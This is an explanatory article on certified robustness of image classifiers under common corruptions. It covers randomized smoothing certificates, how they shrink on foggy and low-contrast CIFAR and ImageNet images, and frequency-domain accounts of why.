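# Certified robustness under distribution shift and frequency-domain corruptions

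## What does a robustness certificate promise about a corrupted image?

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose answers come with certificates. A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer at one given input stays the same for every perturbation of a stated kind and size. The classifiers are usually neural networks that sort images into a fixed set of classes, such as trucks, ships and frogs. Researchers developed certificates as a defence against deliberate tampering, and they nearly always test them on clean images from the same source as the training data. In use, however, cameras produce images degraded by fog, motion blur, sensor noise and compression artefacts. These non-malicious degradations are called common corruptions. They are one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data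 it is used on.

In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2022), Sun, Mehra and colleagues reported that certificates became much smaller on corrupted images, especially under fog, frost and similar weather. Comparing a certificate's size with the size of the corruption makes it easier to see how the certificate can shrink to almost nothing in fog and still be valid.

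### Adversarial perturbations and proofs against them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the classifier's answer without a person noticing. Its size is usually measured by the Euclidean distance between the original and changed inputs, which papers call the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the standard CIFAR-10 collection, is a list of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), here on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two such images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In an example from *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary 56-layer network gave the winning class for one CIFAR-10 image a lead of 10.2 points over its nearest rival, yet the lead fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07. Spread evenly over the image, a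 perturbation of that size changes each colour value by about a third of one grey level out of 255.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, adds such perturbations to the training set. This makes networks harder to fool but doesn't prove they are robust, and stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences of this kind. A certificate guarantees that no attack within its radius can change the prediction. Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though its radius may be tiny. They also stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

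One way to obtain a certificate is bound propagation. It starts from a box around the image, for instance every image whose entries each differ from the original by at most ε, and computes lower and upper limits on the value of every unit, layer by layer. If the lower limit on the winning class's score is above the upper limit on each rival's score, every image in the box receives the same classification. The limits are conservative and become looser with depth. Current tools therefore use linear bounds instead of plain intervals. Where these are inconclusive, the tools use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases (a given unit on, or off) and bounds each separately. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, combines linear bounds with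 branch and bound. Such guarantees are deterministic, but computation limits them: Brau and colleagues note that an exact decision is an NP-complete problem for networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind.

Another method uses Lipschitz networks, whose designers set a limit L in advance on how fast the output can change as the input changes. The winning class's lead divided by L√2 is a certified radius, which takes only one pass through the network to compute. For one such network, this radius was about 0.24 on the CIFAR-10 image mentioned above. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with billions of parameters. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading methods for Euclidean perturbations. Most research on certificates under corruption uses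 randomized smoothing.

### Randomized smoothing step by step

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and needs no knowledge of its inner structure. The underlying network is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier built from it answers by majority vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of every copy, runs the copies through the base classifier, and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that the field still uses. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class A on a noisy copy. If p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns A for every image closer to the original than

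R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. A more general formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), also uses the runner-up's probability p_B. In practice, researchers set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

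Shifting the image by a perturbation δ moves the cloud of noisy copies with it, which changes the share of the cloud that lies in the region of class A. The only thing known about this region is its share of the original cloud, p_A. The proof by Cohen and colleagues therefore considers the worst region consistent with that share, the one that holds the least of the shifted cloud. This region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the norm of δ, and this stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A base classifier could have such a boundary, so nobody can certify a larger ball from p_A alone.

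With σ = 0.25, a common setting, p_A = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 and p_A = 0.99 gives 0.58.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues run 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to count how often that class comes up. From the count they calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p_A at most once in a thousand times, and use it in place of p_A in the formula. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "truck", the bound is about 0.897, and using it instead of 0.9 reduces the radius only from 0.320 to 0.316.

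Using a cautious estimate of p_A reduces the certified radius more when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if all the copies agree, p_A might be slightly below 1 and the agreement due to luck. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains that with n samples and an error probability α, the standard lower bound on p_A cannot exceed α^(1/n). For the usual choice of α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, that limit is 0.99993, so the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Ten times as many samples would increase the 0.95 only to about 1.09.

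All this sampling takes a lot of computation. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using ten to a hundred times fewer samples commonly reduced the radius by about 20%. *Lipschitz Thinking* and *LipNeXt* object to the remaining chance of error. *LipNeXt* calls even a rate below 0.1% unsuitable where security demands an absolute guarantee.

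The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images tends to misclassify noisy copies, which makes p_A low and the radius small or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. Explanations of the losses on foggy images start from this training on noisy images.

### A brightness shift next to the radius

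Adding 0.1 to every entry of a CIFAR-10 image brightens it evenly, provided no pixel clips at white. A person would see the same picture, slightly brighter. The norm of the change is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. That is nearly six times 0.95, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at σ = 0.25, and seventeen times 0.32, the radius at p_A = 0.9. The certificate at the clean image therefore does not cover the brightened one. A radius of 0.95 allows an even shift of about four grey levels out of 255, and a radius of 0.32 allows about one and a half.

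More computing would not help, because certifying a radius of 5.5 at σ = 0.25 would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ unanimous samples. Raising the noise to σ = 1 lifts the ceiling on the radius only to 3.8, still short of the brightness shift. That much noise also destroys much of the image, and in the CIFAR-10 results below, accuracy at σ = 1 is under 50% even without any perturbation.

The mismatch arises because Euclidean distance adds up small changes over thousands of entries. Cohen and colleagues note that on ImageNet, a perturbation of norm 1 could change one pixel by 255 levels or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. The Gaussian noise in the vote is far larger than any certified perturbation, with a typical norm of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25. But the noise is spread over 3,072 independent directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.25 along each. The brightness shift lies entirely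 in one direction, where its length equals 22 standard deviations of the noise.

The standard benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, applies fifteen corruptions from four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the average distance between the corrupted and clean images and found it an order of magnitude above 0.1, so around 1 or more. Typical corruptions fall outside a certified radius of ordinary size, though a mild one may occasionally fall within an unusually large radius.

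A network can still correctly classify an image outside the certified ball. Kireev and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% to 83.4% by training unsmoothed networks against perturbations of norm at most 0.1, although the corruptions lay well outside that radius. They measured this gain but had no proof of robustness to the corruptions.

A corrupted photograph thus raises three questions that the word "robust" tends to run together:

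- Is the smoothed classifier's answer on the corrupted image right?
- How large is the certified radius around the corrupted image?
- Does any certificate cover the corruption itself, so that the answer provably stays the same between the clear photograph and its foggy versions?

The certification theorem applies to a foggy photograph just as it does to a clear one, because it requires no assumption about where the image came from. The certificate protects against further adversarial changes to the foggy image. For example, the classifier may label a foggy truck "ship" with a valid radius of 0.5, or "truck" with p_A = 0.55 and a radius of 0.03. Neither result proves anything about the change from clear to foggy, which requires a different kind of certificate. Researchers have adapted smoothing to some other transformations, including geometric ones.

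For very small corruptions, the radius at the clean image limits the damage. Brau and colleagues show that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method, so the exact radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), can differ between two images by no more than the distance between them. A corruption at distance 0.1 therefore reduces the exact radius by at most 0.1. At distance 5.5, the certificate could be lost completely under the same bound, and how much of it remains can only be found by measurement.

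### From certificate to security

In "Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security", Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object to describing a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. It bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model assigns to a different class. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, and the radius may then bound the distance back to the correct class. Their limiting case is a classifier that returns one fixed class with probability 0.75 for every input. Every image then receives a useless certificate, with a radius of 0.17 at σ = 0.25.

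Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker need not limit changes by the defender's measure of distance. On a CIFAR-10 image, a certified radius in Euclidean distance shrinks by a factor of √3072, or about 55, when distance is measured as the largest change to any single entry. The full factor applies to an even brightness shift, which changes every entry by the same amount. Euclidean certificates are unlikely to cover rotations at all. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker with access to the certificates learns where not to search. They conclude that today's guarantees may provide more "security theater" than security, and that the only reliable and actionable signal at present is a missing certificate.

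Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they worry that buyers will read "certified" as "safe" and drop other precautions. The logical part of their argument is hard to dispute because it follows from the definition of a certificate, and Brau and colleagues make the same point in a tutorial that favours certification. The part about users is weaker, since it relies largely on an analogy with differential privacy, a family of guarantees for personal data, and Cullen and colleagues present no study of people who use certificates. They advise presenting certificates as "constrained assurances tied to specific threat models, perturbation bounds, and data distributions".

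An image can lose its guarantee through a software fault as well as through a corruption such as fog. The theorems concern real numbers, but programs compute with rounded ones. Brau and colleagues cite an audit of a published Lipschitz certifier that certified a model on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

### Scoring a whole test set

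The true label of every image is known in academic tests, unlike in deployment, so the standard scores can count only correct predictions. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly with a certified radius at least that large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with a smoothed classifier whose plain accuracy was 67%.

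The average certified radius, or ACR, summarizes the curve in one number. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the mean certified radius over the test set, with zero for every wrong answer. For example, suppose a test set has four images. Two have correct answers with radii of 0.58 and 0.32, one has a wrong answer with a radius of 0.50, and the procedure abstains on the fourth. The wrong answer and the abstention both count as zero, so the ACR is (0.58 + 0.32 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.225. Certified accuracy on the same images is 50% at radius 0.25 and 25% at radius 0.5.

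Zhai and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10. For classifiers trained with Gaussian noise alone, as Cohen and colleagues proposed, they report these values:

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.416 |
| 0.50 | 65% | 54% | 41% | 32% | 23% | 9% | 0% | 0.491 |
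| 1.00 | 47% | 39% | 34% | 28% | 21% | 14% | 5% | 0.458 |

Certified accuracy in the top row drops to zero at radius 1.00 because sampling limits the certified radius to 0.95. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. As a rough check, straight lines through the top row's points enclose an area of 0.416. More noise raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers it at small ones. In this table the ACR is highest at σ = 0.50, although the classifier at σ = 0.25 gives more correct answers. Later critics have questioned whether the ACR ranks classifiers fairly.

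For corrupted data, Sun and colleagues compute the ACR for each corruption type in a benchmark, then average these values to get the mean ACR (mACR). On CIFAR-10-C, the mACR averages fifteen values. It should be reported alongside the ACR for each type, because a classifier's mACR can stay the same when its certified radii shrink sharply under fog if they grow enough under noise.

### Low and high frequencies

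Fog and noise differ in spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. Broad gradients, such as a sky that pales towards the horizon, have low frequency. Fine detail, such as fur or film grain, has high frequency. The Fourier transform makes the idea exact by rewriting an image as a sum of wave patterns. For one colour channel I of an image d pixels wide and d pixels high, the component with u cycles across the width and v cycles down the height is

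F(u,v) = (1/d) Σ I(x,y) e^(−2πi(ux+vy)/d),

with the sum over all pixel positions (x,y). Each F(u,v) is a complex number. Its absolute value is the amplitude, the strength of that wave, and its angle is the phase, which fixes where the crests fall. The component with u = v = 0 has no cycles and records the average brightness. The inverse transform restores the image exactly. Phase holds most of what makes an object recognisable, a fact that Sun and colleagues use when they design altered training images.

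In natural images, amplitude falls steeply as frequency rises. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by averaging the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation images. These weak high-frequency components can still matter to a classifier. In the same paper, networks trained and tested on ImageNet images containing only the highest frequencies reached more than 50% accuracy, using detail nearly invisible to people. With strong low-pass filtering, which left little more than blobs of colour, accuracy still exceeded 30%.

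Independent Gaussian noise, often called white noise, has the same strength on average at every frequency. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so the noise is weak relative to the image there and much stronger than the image at high frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore treat "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" as relative terms. By that standard, noise is a high-frequency corruption, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies.

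The frequency label a corruption gets, such as blur, depends on the method. Yin and colleagues analyze the difference between the corrupted and clean images. For blur, much of that difference is high-frequency because blur removes fine detail. Sun and colleagues group corruptions by how similar the spectra of the corrupted images look, and they place the blurs in a middle group. Their high-frequency group contains the three kinds of noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, and their low-frequency group contains brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow.

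The certified radius is the same for every frequency. With the factor 1/d in its formula, the transform preserves Euclidean distance, so a ball of radius 0.32 around an image is also a ball of radius 0.32 around its spectrum. The even brightness shift of 0.1 changes only the zero-frequency component, by 3.2 in each of the three colour channels, which gives the same total distance of 5.5 as before. If certificates shrink more in fog than under noise, the difference must come from p_A, which depends on how the base classifier handles foggy images with added Gaussian noise.

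## How much do certificates shrink on corrupted images?

Sun and colleagues certified corrupted images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Their base classifiers were residual networks, a standard design for image recognition, with 110 layers for the CIFAR collections (ResNet-110) and 50 for ImageNet (ResNet-50). The Gaussian noise had σ = 0.25 on CIFAR and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, in both training and the vote. Their baseline followed Cohen and colleagues and was trained on images altered only by Gaussian noise, without corruptions such as fog or blur.

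The test images come from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which each have fifteen corruptions at five severities. To limit the computation, Sun and colleagues certified 500 images for each corruption and severity on CIFAR and 350 on ImageNet, with 100,000 noisy copies per image. CIFAR-10-C still took 37,500 certificates and nearly four billion passes through the network for each classifier. Their tables have no error bars, but the range of possible radii limits the sampling error. At σ = 0.25 every radius lies between 0 and 0.95, so an average over 500 images has a standard error of at most about 0.02. On ImageNet the limit is about 0.05.

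To compare corruptions by frequency, they sorted them by eye into high, middle and low groups, using amplitude spectra averaged over the CIFAR-10 validation images. They call the grouping rough. The high-frequency group includes noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. The middle group includes four blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom) and an elastic warp. The low-frequency group includes brightness, contrast and weather.

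The table gives the ACR for classifiers without special augmentation. SmoothAdv and MACER are two improved training methods, explained below.

| Test set and training | Clean | High | Middle | Low | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.479 | 0.427 | 0.325 | 0.222 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.436 | 0.344 | 0.232 | 0.185 |
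| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 0.238 | 0.208 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

For SmoothAdv and MACER, the group columns are averages of the published values for single corruptions. The middle column for CIFAR-100 is calculated the same way. Sun and colleagues report 0.182 there, but their five single-corruption values average 0.167.

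On CIFAR-10, the baseline loses 6% of its clean ACR on high-frequency corruptions, 23% on the middle group and 35% on low-frequency ones. The order is the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the losses are larger. Over all fifteen corruptions, the mACR is 21% below the clean ACR on CIFAR-10, 29% below it on CIFAR-100 and 57% below it on ImageNet, where it is 0.256. On ImageNet, the baseline loses 36% on high-frequency corruptions, about the same as its low-frequency loss on CIFAR-10. Its ACR in ImageNet fog is 0.013, the same as if one image in a hundred had a radius of 1.3 and the others had none.

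These figures average over the five severities. At the highest severity, the loss on CIFAR-10 reached 54.0% in the worst case. (The preprint by Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, has 56% in one caption.)

ACR varies widely within the low-frequency group. On CIFAR-10 the baseline's ACR is 0.439 under brightness, 0.394 under snow, 0.347 under frost, 0.187 under fog and 0.137 under reduced contrast. Changing the brightness mostly affects the very lowest frequencies, yet it lowers ACR by only 5%, less than pixelation or impulse noise does. Brightness, snow and frost together average 0.393, which is above the middle group. They also average more than the middle group on ImageNet, 0.246 against 0.228, and ACR there is higher under brightness than under any of the three kinds of noise. The low-frequency group therefore ranks last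 because of fog and contrast. The usual summary of the study, "brittle to low-frequency corruptions", is too broad, and an explanation of the pattern has to fit brightness as well as fog.

### Better training and adaptation

SmoothAdv searches within a small distance of each training image for the altered version whose noisy copies the base classifier gets most wrong on average, then trains the classifier on noisy copies of that version. MACER (Zhai et al.) adds a term to the training objective that rewards a larger certified radius. The radius is computed from a count of votes, which has no useful gradient, so the term uses a smooth approximation.

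SmoothAdv and MACER both raise the ACR under all fifteen corruptions, and neither changes the order of the groups. SmoothAdv raises the clean ACR by 13% and the low-frequency ACR by 8%, while MACER raises them by 17% and 14%. The middle group benefits most. The low-frequency loss grows slightly as a share of the clean ACR, from 35% to 37% with SmoothAdv and 36% with MACER.

Sun and colleagues also tried adapting trained networks to the corrupted images. One method recalculates the statistics that a network uses to rescale its internal signals. Another, TENT, also adjusts some of the network's parameters to make its predictions more decisive. The certification theorem requires a fixed base classifier, so they adapted each network once per corruption, on 500 of the 10,000 images, before certifying it. The mACR on CIFAR-10-C fell from 0.363 to 0.356 with the first method and 0.357 with TENT.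 They attributed the failure to the small number of images, which leaves open whether a larger sample would help.

### A second set of measurements

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10-C test in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*. They certified 100 images per corruption and severity at σ = 0.25 for seven training methods, using networks released by the methods' inventors where possible. With plain Gaussian training, the ACR averages 0.406 on the high-frequency group, 0.349 on the middle group and 0.273 on the low-frequency group. These values are about 4%, 18% and 36% below the clean ACR of 0.424, which was measured on the whole test set. The losses are close to those of Sun and colleagues, and fog (0.197) and contrast (0.146) are again the two worst corruptions.

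The ranking of training methods differed between the two studies. Sun and colleagues report a higher mACR on corrupted images for MACER than for SmoothAdv (0.426 against 0.411), while Jeong and colleagues report a higher mACR for SmoothAdv (0.447 against 0.409). The order of the corruptions is thus better established than the order of the methods, which may depend on each method's settings.

Jeong and colleagues proposed CAT-RS, which checks during training how many noisy copies of an image the base classifier gets right. If some are wrong, it drops the hardest copies from the training objective. If all are right, it searches for worse noise and trains on that as well. CAT-RS reached the highest mACR of the seven methods, 0.475, although its training included only one of the fifteen corruptions, Gaussian noise. Its ACR was still 48% lower than on clean images under fog and 59% lower under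 reduced contrast.

Because they report accuracy next to the ACR, their results also show how a certificate shrinks. An ACR can fall because more answers are wrong or because the radii around the correct answers are smaller. Dividing the ACR by the accuracy gives the mean radius of the correct answers. For the Gaussian-trained classifier in fog, this works out as follows:

| Severity of fog | Accuracy | ACR | Mean radius of correct answers |
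|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.360 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.251 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.173 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.078 | 0.25 |

Between the first and second fog severity, accuracy drops by three points, or three images out of a hundred, while the ACR drops by 30%, so most of the early loss comes from smaller radii. Accuracy collapses later, in thick fog. Under Gaussian noise, the ACR hardly changes, from 0.419 at the lowest severity to 0.408 at the highest, as expected for a classifier trained on Gaussian noise.

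Jeong and colleagues ran the same seven methods on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits with a partly different list of corruptions. Fog was again the worst of the fifteen. The Gaussian-trained classifier classified 54.7% of the foggy digits correctly, but its ACR was 0.116, compared with 0.836 under shot noise. The brightness results differed from those on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv raised the ACR under thirteen of the fifteen corruptions, but under brightness it cut the ACR from 0.540 to 0.320 and the accuracy from 91.6% to 68.7%. CAT-RS had almost the same effect. Training for larger certificates can therefore make performance under a particular corruption much worse, at least on digits.

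### A certificate that needs no vote

All these radii come from randomized smoothing. To see whether the pattern depends on smoothing, Sun and colleagues tested CROWN-IBP, a form of bound propagation that combines plain interval bounds with tighter linear ones. It trains the network to classify correctly throughout a region around each image. On the 110-layer network, the bounds were so loose that the ACR was close to zero, and CROWN-IBP could not handle ImageNet. They therefore used an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and compared certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25.

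| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 39.1% | 37.0% | 34.2% | 24.9% |
| Randomized smoothing, Gaussian training | 65.0% | 61.6% | 52.9% | 42.8% |

CROWN-IBP starts from a much lower level, but its relative losses are similar: 5%, 13% and 36%, against 5%, 19% and 34% for smoothing. CROWN-IBP takes no vote over noisy copies, so this is evidence against explanations based only on the noise in that vote. However, the result comes from one small network, and the published figures are group averages, so they do not show whether fog and contrast again cause most of the low-frequency loss.

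*CTBENCH* (2024), a software library and benchmark for certified training, reports accuracy on the corrupted digits of MNIST-C, but not certificates. Networks trained with bound propagation classified these digits more accurately than ordinarily trained networks did, except under the brightness corruption, where adversarial training also failed. A network's rank in certified accuracy on clean digits did little to predict its rank in accuracy on corrupted ones.

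### Are the corruptions simply too hard?

Sun and colleagues say that the drop "points to a methodological shortcoming". They reject the explanation that certificates have to shrink because the corruptions remove what identifies the object. As evidence, they cite networks from three papers, including one by Kireev and colleagues, that keep a high accuracy on all three groups of corruptions at every severity. These networks are empirically robust, meaning that they do well in tests, but they have no certificates.

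This shows that the corrupted images still contain enough information to be recognizable, but not that a smoothed classifier could have achieved a large certified radius on them. A smoothed classifier has a harder task because it must recognize the corrupted image with Gaussian noise added. Reducing the contrast weakens the image but not the noise, and the combination may be unrecognizable to any classifier. Sun and colleagues report no test of the comparison networks on corrupted images with added noise.

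Accuracy is also too coarse a measure for this purpose. In the fog results above, accuracy changed by three points while the ACR fell by almost a third. An empirically robust network could likewise make the same predictions, and so have the same accuracy, while its margin, the distance to the nearest image that it classifies differently, became much smaller.

The comparison networks were also trained differently. Sun and colleagues picked them because they were among the top performers on CIFAR-10-C, and they had been designed for robustness, with heavily altered or adversarially perturbed training images. The baseline was trained with only Gaussian noise. A difference in their results could come from the training, the demand for a certificate, or both, so a fair test would hold the training fixed.

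A weaker version of their claim has better support. On the same foggy images, Jeong and colleagues obtained an ACR of 0.197 with Gaussian training and 0.293 with CAT-RS, so about a third of the larger figure depends on the training method, not the fog. Augmented training images bring further gains. It is unknown how much of the remaining loss is avoidable.

### Larger models and denoisers

The networks in these tests are small by current standards, and the best smoothed classifiers now use denoised smoothing, in which a separate network removes the Gaussian noise from each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step. The classifier can be a large pretrained model that was never trained on noisy images.

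*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) comes closest to a corruption test of such a system. Jeong and Shin combined a 50-million-parameter diffusion model with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer was pretrained with CLIP, which uses captioned images. At σ = 0.25, the basic version of this system scored 92.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 88.8% on CIFAR-10-C. This four-point drop is much smaller than the twelve-point drop of the Gaussian-trained network of Jeong and colleagues (from 76.6% to 64.4%).

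The two losses are not directly comparable, however. Whenever the vote was inconclusive, Jeong and Shin used the answer of the unsmoothed transformer, which carries no certificate and scores 93.4% on CIFAR-10-C by itself. Their main results do not break the score down by corruption, so the average could be high despite a failure on fog. They report certified radii only for clean images, where this system has an ACR of 0.527. Jeong and Shin therefore show that a large smoothed system can remain accurate on corrupted images if it may fall back on an uncertified answer, but the size of its certificates on those images is unknown.

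There appears to be no published measurement of certified radius on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C for a diffusion denoiser or a large pretrained classifier. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) certifies the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) reports robustness to shifted data and certified accuracy as separate results. The covariate shift in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) is the mismatch between clean images and the denoiser's imperfect output, rather than image corruption. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) finds that certified robustness carries over to new image domains, which is a different kind of shift from corruption.

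An older accuracy test gives some reason to expect the familiar pattern. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) put a related denoiser in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and added Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 to each image before denoising it. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 84.7% under the noise corruptions and by about three points under blur. It fell from 86.2% to 78.0% in the weather category, which includes fog, and from 78.8% to 73.4% in the digital category, which includes contrast.

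## Why do smoothed classifiers fail most on low-frequency corruptions?

The usual explanation is that Gaussian noise in training hides the fine detail of a photograph, so the network learns to classify by broad shapes and shading and does badly when fog disturbs them. Tests of single frequencies support this explanation. However, fog and reduced contrast also weaken the whole image relative to the noise, which shrinks certificates regardless of frequency.

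### Two meanings of spectral bias

In learning theory, spectral bias is the order in which a network learns functions of different frequencies. A classifier is a function that turns an image into a score for each class, and its frequency is how quickly those scores fluctuate as the input changes from one image to another. Spatial frequency instead describes how brightness varies within a single image.

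In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer network with one input to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles each, and tracked how much of each wave appeared in its output. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. Random changes to the trained network's parameters also damaged the fast waves more. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that the fast waves come later partly because rapidly fluctuating functions need large parameters, which grow only gradually in training. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives the same order mathematically for simplified networks and confirms it in experiments with deep ones. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), later researchers explained this order for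 some architectures with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a network's output changes during training.

In studies of corrupted images, spectral bias usually means that a model is more sensitive to some spatial frequencies than to others. Two simple classifiers show that this has little to do with learning order. One compares the sum of all pixel values with a threshold. The other does the same after multiplying the pixels by +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern. The two sums are equally simple functions of the image, but the first responds only to average brightness, which is the lowest spatial frequency, and the second responds only to the highest.

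Smoothing favours slowly varying functions, but it does not by itself favour low spatial frequencies. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, show that for two classes the vote is a convolution that averages the base classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ damps fluctuations of angular frequency k in these answers by a factor of exp(−σ²k²/2). The noise is equally strong in every direction, so at a given k the damping is the same whether the answers fluctuate with the amount of haze or grain in the image. Any uneven sensitivity to spatial frequency must come from the base classifier and the images it was trained on.

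The two meanings of frequency are partly connected in photographs, whose strongest components have low spatial frequency. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured function frequency in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and found that the learning-order bias is sensitive to these low frequencies. *Image quality measurements and denoising using Fourier Ring Correlations* (2022) tested whether denoising networks prefer low frequencies as such or only strong signals, using photographs altered to have equal average power at every frequency. It concludes that networks learn to denoise stronger signals better. If the same holds for classifiers, their sensitivity to a frequency depends on the strength of the image signal relative to the noise at that frequency.

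### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity to spatial frequency with a tool called the Fourier heat map. For each frequency (i,j), they built a pattern U of norm 1 that contains only that wave. They then replaced every test image X with

X + r v U,

where v is the chosen norm of the perturbation and r is +1 or −1 at random. They perturbed each colour channel independently. The error rate on these images gives the colour of one point on the map, which has the lowest frequencies at its centre and the highest at its edges. For CIFAR-10 they used v = 4 and 1,000 test images. On one channel of 32 by 32 pixels, a wave of norm 4 raises and lowers the values by up to 0.18, or 45 grey levels out of 255, so it is easy to see.

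An ordinarily trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) connects this to the statistics of photographs, because a wave of fixed size is small compared with the image's content at low frequencies and large compared with it at high ones. Training with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples made the network far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the very lowest. To show this low-frequency loss more clearly, Yin and colleagues added noise of norm 8 restricted to a narrow band around zero frequency. The ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

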